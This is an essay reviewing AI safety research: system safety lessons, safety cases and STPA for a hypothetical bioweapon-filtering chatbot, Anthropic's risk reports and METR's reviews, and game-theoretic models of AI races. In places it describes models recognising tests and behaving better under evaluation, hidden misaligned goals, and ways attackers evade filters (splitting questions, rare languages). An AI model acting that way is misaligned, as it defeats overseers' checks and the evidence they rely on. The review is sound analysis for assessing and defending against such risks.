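In the University of York post *A tale of two research communities* (2020), Francis Rhys Ward described two groups that both said they worked on "AI safety". One group, from safety engineering, set safety requirements for autonomous machines and collected evidence that the machines met them. The other, the longtermist community, worried about AI more intelligent than people. Ward had worked in York's safety engineering programme and was about to start a doctorate on safe AI, and he wanted the groups to learn from each other. He thought the engineers should take the problem of powerful systems with the wrong goals more seriously.

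Dobbe was more critical. He wrote in 2022 that neither AI research nor policy proposals had absorbed the lessons of system safety, and he named the 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues as an example of too narrow a focus. He organised his chapter around seven lessons from Leveson's 2012 book, *Engineering a Safer World*:

1. High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety.
2. Accidents involve the whole system of people and technology, and a chain of events can't describe them adequately.
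3. Probabilities may not be the best way to understand risk.
4. Operators' errors are a product of their surroundings.
5. Highly reliable software is not necessarily safe.
6. Systems tend to drift towards higher risk.
7. Blame is the enemy of safety.

Dobbe applied these lessons to harms other than crashes. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, authorities used a risk classification system and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. In Dobbe's analysis, the system met one of the four conditions for control, since it influenced decisions, but failed the other three. It used illegitimate data, had no safeguards, and included no information about what a false accusation would do to a family. Better predictions would have reduced false accusations, but families would still have needed a way to appeal.

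*Unsafe at any AUC* goes further than Dobbe. It cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a 2008 chapter by Eliezer Yudkowsky and a 2021 paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues as examples of the assumption that AI is so new that safety "must be reinvented from scratch", but it doesn't quote a passage from any of the three to support this. Ignoring an older literature is different from claiming that it can't work, and the paper would need to show which of the two each writer did.

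### What 383 papers can show

The review by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh seems to contradict these critics, since it presents AI safety as a natural extension of older safety research. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh followed up the references in 11 influential works, including the 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues. They ended their search in November 2023 and sorted the 383 papers they kept by eight kinds of risk. The largest group covered noisy and unusual data, followed by poor monitoring and badly specified systems. The smallest, "undesirable behavior", included papers on agents that modify themselves or resist correction, and the few papers that discuss existential risk directly.

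The search terms probably affected this ranking. A paper had to contain a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" is the usual term for methods that tolerate noisy data. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also excluded papers that applied only to one narrow use of AI, which may have removed some papers on traditional safety engineering.

A more serious limitation is that the review compared the papers' subjects with those of older fields but did not trace which older works the papers cite. It therefore can't show whether researchers took a problem from an older field or arrived at it independently.

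Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's findings may even support Dobbe. They compare much of the work on classifying data to reliability engineering, which tries to make components work consistently. Leveson's first lesson is that reliability is not the same as safety. They also found relatively little testing of physical AI systems in the real world, where the people and organisations around a system would matter most.

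### Goals that nobody programmed

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives a common reply to the engineers, which is that software safety engineering assumes people explicitly programmed the system's control structure. A modern AI system instead learns its control structure during training and stores it in numbers that people can't easily interpret, so engineers can't rely on the older methods alone.

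This is a better reply to software engineering than to system safety, because Leveson's controllers include pilots and managers, whom nobody programmed either. But investigators at Cali could work out what the pilot believed from his chart. Engineers have no comparable record of what a large neural network has learned to pursue, so they can't easily check its goal or its model, which are two of the four conditions for control.

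Dobbe partly concedes this. He says that building safety constraints into a learning system is notoriously hard, and that nobody has a workable method for doing so at scale. He therefore recommends expecting the model to fail and concentrating on the safeguards around it. That is good advice for a car, but it is less reassuring for an AI system that might be able to find gaps in its safeguards, which none of the machines in Leveson's examples could do.

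## Safety cases and hazard analysis brought into AI after 2021

A company that follows Dobbe's advice and relies on safeguards around its model still has to show that those safeguards are good enough. Safety engineers already had methods for doing this, and AI governance researchers began to borrow them openly around 2023. That year, Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett of GovAI reviewed ten risk assessment techniques from other industries, from simple checklists to Leveson's method of hazard analysis, and suggested how companies trying to build very advanced AI could use them.

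The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* (2023), a briefing for Britain's AI summit that November, described how British regulators oversee medicines, food, finance, transport and energy, where their goals include public trust and fair prices as well as safety. The institute found no perfect analogue for AI. It also warned that many of AI's risks depend on how a system works in a particular use rather than on the underlying model's abilities.

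### A safety case for a chatbot

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. British regulators have long required safety cases for nuclear plants, and they extended the requirement to offshore oil after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The burden of proof is on the operator, who has to show that the platform is safe.

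Marie Buhl and colleagues proposed in 2024 that developers write safety cases for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), to guide both their own decisions and those of regulators. The same year, Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the arguments a developer could make into four kinds:

- Inability: the model can't cause a catastrophe.
- Control: the model could cause one, but outside measures would stop it.
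- Trustworthiness: the model could cause one but wouldn't.
- Deference: AI advisers that have proved credible judge the model to be safe.

They expected inability to be the first argument to fail as models improved.

Bloomfield and Rushby, engineers who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, explain in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) how to build one from claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement about the system, evidence supports it, and an argument is the reasoning by which smaller claims establish a larger one.

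Suppose a company wants to release a chatbot built on a model that can produce dangerous biological information. The company has added a filter, a separate program that checks every reply and blocks any that would help someone make a biological weapon. The company's main claim is that, over the next year, fewer than 1 in 10,000 attempts to get such help from the chatbot will succeed. Nobody can test that directly, so the company divides it into three smaller claims.

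| Claim | Evidence | A doubt to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Every reply passes through the filter | Engineers inspected the software and its logs | A new app might reach the model by another route |
| The filter stops all but 1 in 10,000 attempts | Experts tried to get past it and failed | An attacker could split one dangerous question into twenty innocent ones |
| The filter will work as well all year | The company will repeat the tests after every update | Attackers may share new tricks between tests |

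This is a control argument in Clymer's terms. If all three claims are true, the main claim must also be true, which is the standard Bloomfield and Rushby set for each step of an argument. They call the doubts in the last column "defeaters". Before finishing the case, the company must refute each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk.

They also ask how much each piece of evidence adds to what people already believed, and whether it would fit the opposite claim equally well. An absence of reported attacks would count for little, because the company would receive no reports whether nobody had succeeded or successful attackers had kept quiet.

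A safety case can also become a paper exercise. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod that had a safety case caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and that a careful one would have revealed the fire risk. Leveson has similarly argued that people whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that complacency and confirmation bias are the main dangers, so they emphasise defeaters.

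### Hazard analysis with STPA

The chatbot's safety case has a larger gap than any of the doubts in the table. Its main claim covers only help from the chatbot, so the claim would still be true if someone stole the model and ran it without the filter. Engineers use hazard analysis to find such gaps before they decide what to claim.

Leveson's method is called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It applies her view that accidents come from inadequate control, and it has four steps:

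1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Here the main loss is deaths from a biological weapon, and the hazard is that someone gets help from the model by any route, including theft. The company might add a second loss, medical research that stalls because the chatbot refuses to answer.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what controls each part and what feedback they receive. The filter controls the replies, safety staff control the filter, and managers control the staff through budgets and deadlines. Logs and alarms carry information back up.
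3. Look for unsafe control actions. For every action, the analyst asks what happens if a controller fails to take it, takes it when it is harmful, takes it at the wrong time, or stops too soon or continues too long.
4. Work out why each unsafe action might occur, and change the design or the organisation to prevent it.

The next table applies the last two steps to one control action, the filter stopping a reply.

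| Unsafe action | Example | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| The filter doesn't stop a dangerous reply | A new phone app shows unfiltered replies | The app's developers didn't know they had to connect the filter |
| It stops a harmless reply | A vaccine researcher can't get an answer | Staff made the filter stricter after a scare and never reviewed the change |
| It stops a dangerous reply too late | The user has already read half of it | Managers wanted replies to appear word by word |
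| It stops checking too soon | The dangerous part comes late in a long conversation | Checking whole conversations cost too much |

Most of these causes lie outside the filter, so testing the filter alone might not reveal them. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous content) that it had not noticed earlier. The company then retroactively worsened its rating for the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons. An analyst using STPA would ask both why the gap opened and why no feedback revealed it for eleven months.

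In 2024, Shalaleh Rismani, Roel Dobbe and AJung Moon applied STPA to three AI systems, one using linear regression, one using reinforcement learning and one using a generative model. They found that its main concepts and steps carried over with a few adaptations, even though the systems were opaque and their abilities uncertain.

In 2025, Simon Mylius put STPA to a harder test by applying it to a safety case sketched by Tomek Korbak and colleagues. They had described how a company might argue that an AI agent working inside it could not leak sensitive data. Mylius used STPA to list unsafe control actions in that scenario, and concluded that the method can identify possible causes of accidents that a less structured analysis may miss. This is encouraging, but neither study could show that companies using STPA have fewer accidents.

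### What a clean test record proves

The most difficult of the chatbot's three claims to support with tests is that the filter stops all but 1 in 10,000 attempts. Suppose experts make 300 independent attempts and the filter stops them all. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is

(1 − p)^n

If a filter fails 1 per cent of the time, the chance of 300 successes in a row is 0.99^300, or 4.9 per cent, and a worse filter would have an even lower chance. Statisticians therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 per cent. More generally, solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for the failure rate p gives an upper bound of about 3/n after n trials without a failure.

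| Attempts, all stopped | Upper bound on the failure rate | Successful attacks this allows in 20,000 real attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 200 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 2 |

So the company needs about 30,000 attempts with none getting through to support its claim, a hundred times as many as it has. If one of the 300 attempts had got through, the upper bound would have been about 1.6 per cent.

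Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a critical aircraft system that must fail less than once in a billion hours. Showing this by testing alone would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Engineers therefore depend on understanding how the system works, and use tests to check that understanding. AI developers lack a detailed understanding of their models, so they have to rely more on tests, which Bloomfield and Rushby think provide very little confidence.

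The 3/n rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If the 300 attempts were all variations on ten tricks, they might provide little more evidence than ten trials, and ten trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent. A difference between tests and real use can be worse. Suppose the filter fails half the time when an attacker writes in a rare language, and the experts never tried one. If a tenth of real attempts are in such a language, at least 5 per cent of all attempts will succeed. The company could run 30,000 more tests in English without learning anything about this weakness.

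According to *Unsafe at any AUC*, Boeing argued to regulators that the successful performance of a new 737 MAX subsystem in a military tanker was sufficient evidence of its safety. The version in the 737 MAX differed in important ways that pilots didn't know about, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

Unlike an aircraft part, an AI model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in real use. A longer test would then only make a false result look more certain. Anyone who relies on the 3/n rule therefore has to argue separately that the model behaves the same way in both settings. Bloomfield and Rushby describe this as the step "from something measured to something useful", and say that AI evaluation lacks the theories to justify it.

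### How much risk, and who checks

Even a perfect test would not settle how much risk is acceptable. British safety regulators generally treat a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000 as the most an industry may impose on a member of the public, and a risk of 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. In 2024, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommended that AI companies set similar risk thresholds. They considered estimates of AI risk too unreliable to be the main basis for release decisions, so they proposed that companies use the risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, which are easier to test.

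The chatbot example shows why they were cautious. If the chatbot receives 20,000 attempts a year and meets its target, 2 will succeed. If 1 in 1,000 successful attackers then kills many people, the yearly chance of such an attack is about 0.2 per cent. But the 1 in 1,000 figure is a guess, and if the true figure is 1 in 10, the yearly chance is nearly 20 per cent.

Bloomfield and Rushby add that which risks are tolerable is a social and political question, because the answer depends on who bears the risk and who benefits. People seem to tolerate car deaths more readily than train or plane deaths. They may also tolerate a small harm until an AI system repeats it on a vast scale. A company that sets its own threshold for tolerable risk is deciding this for everyone else.

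The three lines of defence model, which Schuett applied to AI companies, sets out who checks for risks. He argued that it could expose gaps in a company's risk management and help the board oversee managers. At the chatbot's company, the second line, a separate risk team, should catch a gap in the filter that was missed by the engineers running it. The model can't make up for a lack of outside inspectors, because all three lines work for the same company.

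### The complaint that the borrowing is shallow

Bloomfield and Rushby presented their paper at a conference of the UK AI Safety Institute in November 2024, when most company safety frameworks were new or still in preparation. They compared these frameworks with eight steps that engineers follow for a system such as an autopilot:

1. Describe the environment in which the system will work.
2. State what the system should do.
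3. Analyse the hazards.
4. Set safety requirements.
5. Check that the requirements deal with every hazard.
6. Specify how the system will work.
7. Build it and verify that it meets the specification and the safety requirements.
8. Make the overall case that it is safe.

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure of verification. They trace the failures that have caused accidents to an earlier step, in which engineers approved requirements that missed or mishandled a hazard. On the 737 MAX, for example, nobody had dealt properly with what would happen if a single sensor failed.

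Bloomfield and Rushby found that AI developers relied mainly on red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave, and on adjusting the model in response. They compared this to a fox guarding a henhouse. None of the company or national frameworks they examined mentioned independent guards that check a system while it runs, or several layers of defence. Even "guaranteed safe AI", a research programme seeking mathematical guarantees, explicitly covered only steps 1, 4 and 7. It left out hazard analysis, validation of the requirements and the overall case, which they consider the most important and error-prone steps.

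Part of this criticism is now out of date. The filters that Anthropic activated in May 2025 are guards in Bloomfield and Rushby's sense, because they check the output of another system. But a guard should be simple enough for engineers to be very confident in it, and a filter that is a trained model is opaque in some of the same ways as the model it checks.

AI developers can fairly object that the eight steps weren't designed for their products, and Bloomfield and Rushby accept much of this. The first five steps are difficult because a general-purpose model has no fixed environment, and the next two are difficult because nobody understands its workings in detail. They suggest working through the steps for representative applications and asking which general claims about a model would be most useful to the companies that build on it.

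Dobbe draws a more radical conclusion in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, his response to the International AI Safety Report of January 2025. The report, written by 96 experts, recommended system safety approaches at the start of its section on managing risk but not in its executive summary, and it defined safety mainly as avoiding harmful outputs. Dobbe argues that nobody can call a model safe without knowing how people will use it. Weather forecasts are often wrong, for example, but pilots can still fly safely because they get updates and know how to respond to sudden changes. An accurate facial recognition system can still be dangerous if its owner uses it to persecute people. He therefore considers "safe general-purpose AI" a contradiction in terms, and thinks simpler models will often be the better choice where safety is critical.

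This objection is strong against a safety case that calls a model safe for every purpose, but weaker against a case about one severe hazard. The chatbot's developer doesn't need to know what each customer will do to argue that none of them will get help with a biological weapon. But the developer does need to know every way people can reach the model, which again requires analyzing the whole system.

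### Anthropic's reports and METR's reviews

Anthropic has published several documents that resemble safety cases. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed whether the company's models might act against people's wishes in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. They judged the risk very low but not fully negligible. They wrote it as practice for obligations that the company's scaling policy might later impose, and published it with an internal review and one by METR.

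Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is much more elaborate. Its section on misalignment, meaning AI systems acting on goals their developers did not intend, contains eight numbered claims, several of them divided into smaller ones. Anthropic uses three of Clymer's four kinds of argument. It argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities (inability), that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely (trustworthiness), and that its safeguards would probably stop much of the harm (control). It also claims separately that its analysis of possible threats is sufficient, so critics can challenge that directly.

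The report also lists weaknesses in its own case. Models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and their abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as they grow. The report includes Claude's review of the assessment, but this can't count as independent evidence about whether Claude, Anthropic's own model, is trustworthy. Anthropic raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", which at least suggests the exercise was not a formality.

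In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of the models' training or Anthropic's safeguards. They judged the report's evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that the same methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than readers of that version would suppose.

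In effect, METR accepted the inability argument and was much less convinced by the other two. This is worrying because better models will undermine the inability argument. METR's criticism also differs from Bloomfield and Rushby's. Anthropic had adopted the form of a safety case, with explicit claims and admitted doubts, but it lacked strong enough evidence for some of the claims. More reading in safety engineering might improve the argument, but nobody will learn from it how to detect a hidden goal in a neural network.

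Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not check the underlying data. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. METR had much wider access for its November assessment of AI research at Anthropic, and had the right to disclose whether the company had redacted anything.

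Outside review can lead to corrections. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated AI research. METR then prepared a second review to cover the changes it expected Anthropic to make.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that the field is ready for formal verification. She argues that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. A good score on an alignment test may only show that training taught the model to pass such tests. Anthropic's eight claims are structured, but an outsider can check a phrase such as "very unlikely" only if there is an agreed number for it. Two readers who take it to mean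 1 in 20 and 1 in 1,000 can accept the same safety case and still disagree about the risk by a factor of 50.

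## Game-theoretic models of an AI race

A company that takes six months to build a careful safety case may lose its lead to a rival that doesn't. Early AI governance researchers used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out how much developers would compromise on safety under this pressure. By then, economists had been modelling races between inventors for more than thirty years, and international relations scholars had been modelling arms races for even longer.

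### Capability, safety and enmity

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is a random number between 0 and some maximum, µ. It chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (no risk). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

c − s

The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and the outcome then depends only on that team's safety level, s. The AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster that ruins everyone with probability 1 − s.

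A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues call e the team's enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care which team wins safely, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

The maximum capability, µ, determines how much capability matters compared with reducing safety. If µ is 0.1, the weakest possible team can catch the strongest by giving up a tenth of its safety. If µ is 10, a team that abandons every precaution makes up only a tenth of the largest possible gap in capability.

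Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own, under three conditions. With no information, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. With private information, each team knows only its own capability, and with public information, every team knows every team's capability.

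### Two teams that know each other's strength

The public case is the easiest to work out for two teams. Call the gap between their capabilities Δ, and suppose the stronger team chooses safety s. The weaker team can still win by reducing its own safety to just below s − Δ, and its expected payoff is then about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s. So it will overtake only if

s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which means s > Δ/e

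The leader can therefore choose a safety level of Δ/e without falling behind, or full safety if Δ/e is 1 or more. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula without showing the intermediate steps.

With a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. Halving the enmity to 0.5 raises the leader's safety level to 0.6 and cuts the chance of disaster to 40 per cent. The weaker team is then indifferent between drawing level and losing. It would have to lower its own safety level to 0.3 to draw level, which would give it an expected payoff of 0.3. Losing gives it the same expected payoff (half of 0.6). If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8 instead, the weaker team could win with a level just under 0.5. Its expected payoff would then be just under 0.5, compared with 0.4 from losing.

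Racing leaves both teams worse off than an agreement binding them to full safety would. At an enmity of 0.5, their expected payoffs are 0.6 and 0.3 if they race, but 1 and 0.5 under such an agreement. The leader can't get this result by adopting full safety alone, because the other team would overtake it. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggested building trust between teams, sharing discoveries, merging projects and negotiating agreements.

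### When knowing more makes things worse

The next table applies their formulas to four races. Each percentage is the chance of disaster, averaged over the teams' possible capabilities.

| Teams | Enmity | Maximum capability (µ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
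| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the first row, complete ignorance removes the danger. A team that cuts its safety from 1 to 0.99 raises its chance of winning by only half a percentage point, because it doesn't know whether the race is close. The cut also adds a percentage point of risk in the half of cases the team would have won anyway, which cancels the gain, so neither team has a reason to start cutting. Under public information, two teams that learn they are almost equal have to give up nearly all their safety.

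Armstrong and colleagues called this "the curse of too much information". In their model, having no information is always safest, but whether private or public information is safer varies. In the last row, where enmity is low and skill matters little, public information is safer.

Adding teams to a race usually makes it more dangerous. The exception is a race with private information in which skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams take risks there, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many rivals.

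### What economists had already worked out

Economic models of patent races start from a similar setup. In *Market Structure and Innovation*, Loury (1979) modeled firms competing for a reward that goes only to the first to introduce an invention. The date of success depends partly on luck, but a firm that spends more on research can expect to succeed sooner. Loury concluded that each firm spends less as the number of rivals grows, and that free entry can attract more firms than is good for society.

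An example shows why too many firms might enter. Suppose an invention is worth 100, each firm must spend 20 to compete, and all have an equal chance of winning. Firms will keep entering until there are five, because each then expects to earn exactly what it spends. If one firm would have succeeded just as surely and quickly, 80 of the 100 spent on research is wasted. Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1980 that competing firms can spend more on research in total than is best for society, partly by duplicating each other's work.

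Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, changed one assumption and reversed Loury's first result. Loury's firms commit their whole research budget at the start, so an extra rival makes the money less likely to earn anything, and each firm spends less. Lee and Wilde's firms pay as they go and stop when somebody wins. A fast rival then also shortens the time a firm has to pay, and each firm spends more as the number of rivals grows. Two nearly identical models can thus lead to opposite conclusions about competition, which is a good reason for caution about any single model of an AI race.

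The closest match to the AI race model comes from a neighbouring branch of economics, in Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen's 1981 analysis of tournaments in which workers compete for a promotion. They found that workers try harder when the gap between the winner's and loser's pay is larger, and less hard when luck has more influence on the result. In the no-information version of "Racing to the Precipice", enmity corresponds to the pay gap and unknown capability corresponds to luck. The equation for how much safety a team gives up has nearly the same form as Lazear and Rosen's equation for effort.

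Arms-race models have less in common with the AI race model. In the best-known one, by the physicist Lewis Fry Richardson, each country adds weapons in response to the other's stock and its own grievances, while cost holds it back. If the countries react to each other more strongly than cost restrains them, both stocks grow without limit. Grievance resembles enmity in the AI race model, but Richardson's race has no finish line or prize. In 1958, the political scientist Samuel Huntington distinguished races for more weapons from races for better ones, and a race to build advanced AI belongs to the second kind.

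Armstrong and colleagues call their subject an "AI arms race" in the first sentence of their abstract, yet their seven references all deal with machine intelligence or dangerous information, and none is about arms races, patent races or tournaments. By the strict test, their account of how enmity and chance affect effort is reinvention, because it matches tournament theory in specific ways and they don't cite that theory. But they added an important risk that the older models lack, since a hasty AI team endangers its rivals and everybody else, while a hasty firm in Loury's race mostly wastes its own money. Their result about information also went beyond the older work, although it turned out to depend on a strong assumption.

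### What happens when the assumptions change

In the original model, the team that is ahead always wins, however small its lead. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) let chance affect the outcome after teams have chosen their level of safety. If a slight lead gives a team only a 55 per cent chance of winning, cutting corners to get that lead is much less attractive. The paper found that public information then leads rivals to compete less if they learn they are far apart, but to reduce safety drastically if they learn they are close. Public information is more dangerous than private information only when small leads are very likely to decide the race. Otherwise it is safer, which is a point in favour of laws that make AI companies disclose their progress.

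*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 draft, draws on a wider literature than Armstrong and colleagues did. It cites Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis on arms races, Huntington's distinction, and the economics of contests. It also considers a race in which the loser's AI, as well as the winner's, can cause a disaster. This makes the race more dangerous, partly because losers tend to have cut more corners and partly because each side can leave safety to the other.

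Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, added time to the model. Two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology, such as an AI weapon. In each period, a state can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or use a weaker version that it understands better.

Stafford and colleagues' first surprising result is that safety research can increase the danger. In one example, enmity is fairly low, one state is ahead, and the weaker version of the technology carries a 5 per cent risk of disaster each time a state uses it. If the most powerful version carries a 21 per cent risk, both states can hold back until the one behind catches up, and then use only the weaker version. If engineers reduce that risk to 16 per cent, both states use their most powerful version at once, and the overall risk rises. Economists call this risk compensation. For example,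 Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that people drove safer cars more dangerously. Stafford and colleagues use the standard term, and they don't conclude that safety research is bad, since a large enough improvement still lowers the risk, as does any improvement to a technology that states would use anyway.

Their second result is that a wide gap is not always safe. A laggard that is too far behind to win gives up, as it does in some patent-race models. But if enmity is high and the laggard's technology gives it a real chance, it may gamble on a weapon it barely understands. If it caught up, it would be more careful, because it could get the same performance at less risk. In such cases, other countries might make the world safer by helping the laggard. Stafford and colleagues warn against treating this as a general rule, and suggest that reducing enmity, which never raises the risk in their model,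 may work better.

The draft discusses the literatures on patent races and arms races at length and explains how its model differs from both. It doesn't cite Loury, Lee and Wilde, or Dasgupta and Stiglitz, but it hardly needs to because it cites their successors. Researchers in this field could overlook each other's work as well as that of economists. The draft's reference list omits "Racing to the Precipice", which is stranger because that paper also used the word "enmity" and came from an institute where the draft's work had been presented.

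Some of these models also suggest ways out of a race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Under some conditions, both sides would keep to the pact without anyone enforcing it.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added shared profits to the original model, using a proposal that AI firms promise in advance to donate part of any enormous gains. If firms pledge a share τ of the prize, and each thinks a donation of the whole prize would be a fraction d as bad as a disaster, they behave as if their enmity were

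e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd)

In the two-team race with a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, suppose both firms pledge half the prize and value donated money at 80 per cent of money they keep, so that d is 0.2. Their effective enmity falls to 0.28. This is less than the gap, so the leader chooses full safety and the chance of disaster falls from 40 per cent to zero. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.6 to 0.9 and the other firm's from 0.3 to 0.65.

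Bova and colleagues found that firms have more to gain from such a pledge when the race is more dangerous, and that learning each other's capabilities rarely gives them a reason to abandon it. These results assume that every competitor signs and the winner pays, though Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. They borrowed from the economics of public goods to design a contract that takes effect only once everyone has joined, but they cite only one paper on research races, from 2006, about firms that publish findings defensively.

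Economists have also modelled the AI race. In *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, Naudé and Dimitri (2018) treated it as a contest and considered how public policy could make it less dangerous. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) modelled firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed. If the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though each would expect to be worse off if it succeeded. This resembles Loury's result about excessive entry, but with far more at stake than wasted research. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that mergers could help in some circumstances, whereas economists more often worry that mergers leave too little competition.

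### People and chatbots in the race

All these results follow from assumptions about how competitors behave, which almost nobody had tested until recently. *To regulate or not*, a 2019 paper by The Anh Han and colleagues, provided a version of the race that people could play. Over many rounds, developers choose between safe work and unsafe work, which is faster but puts the developer who does it at risk.

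Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 338 people online to play in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, but risked losing everything. This risk rose with the winner's share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. In the 60 per cent group, a winner who had chosen the unsafe option half the time had a 30 per cent chance of ending with nothing.

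Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered predictions failed. People in the 90 per cent group were no more careful than people in the 60 per cent group, and participants' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. Later exploratory analysis found that when the players were level and a participant had just played safe, an unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds that the participant would play unsafe next by about 80 per cent.

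The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After both players had chosen safely, participants who were behind made more unsafe choices, but this association was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After only the participant had chosen unsafely, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction.

Fernández Domingos and Han cite work from both literatures, by Loury and by Armstrong and colleagues. Their experiment supports the idea that recklessness spreads from one competitor to another. It can't show that competition causes recklessness, because every participant had a rival. It also leaves out the main feature of "Racing to the Precipice", since an unsafe player could ruin only themselves.

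Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven AI language models and extended it to up to five players. Models that chose the unsafe option about equally often could respond quite differently to risk and to their opponents, and adding players had no consistent effect. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of who was ahead. Their choices could also change when Pham and colleagues presented the same game differently, so it's hard to say how much the models were responding to the race itself.

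## What the political economy of technology adds to race models

Armstrong and colleagues took as given a set of teams that all wanted to be first to build the same machine. They did not ask who paid for the teams or whether anyone could have built a different machine. Scholars of the political economy of technology start with those questions, and their answers can change the advice people draw from a race model.

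Race models usually take four things as given: the players, their goals, a single finish line, and the direction of the technology. Armstrong and colleagues openly make the last assumption, writing that "there is little we can do" about µ, which measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners, because it is "largely determined by the technology". They then suggest, in one sentence, favouring research paths on which risk-taking brings little advantage.

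The suggestion deserved more space. When every team knows every team's capability, the chance of disaster in the model's formula depends only on the number of teams and the ratio of µ to enmity. With two teams and both quantities at 0.5, it is 67 per cent. Either halving the enmity or doubling µ cuts it to 42 per cent. Steering the technology to raise µ would therefore be as useful as reconciling the rivals.

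### Two ways to automate a machine tool

After the Second World War, American engineers had two ways to automate the machine tools that cut metal parts. General Electric developed record-playback in 1946 and 1947. A machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements, which it could then repeat. With numerical control, which the US Air Force and MIT developed between 1949 and 1959, a programmer described the shape mathematically and converted the description into cutting commands.

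The early numerical control machines performed poorly. According to Noble's *Social Choice in Machine Design*, their designers thought the programming would be trivial because they did not realise how much machinists knew. Numerical control won out even though development alone cost the military $62 million and the machines were too expensive for small firms.

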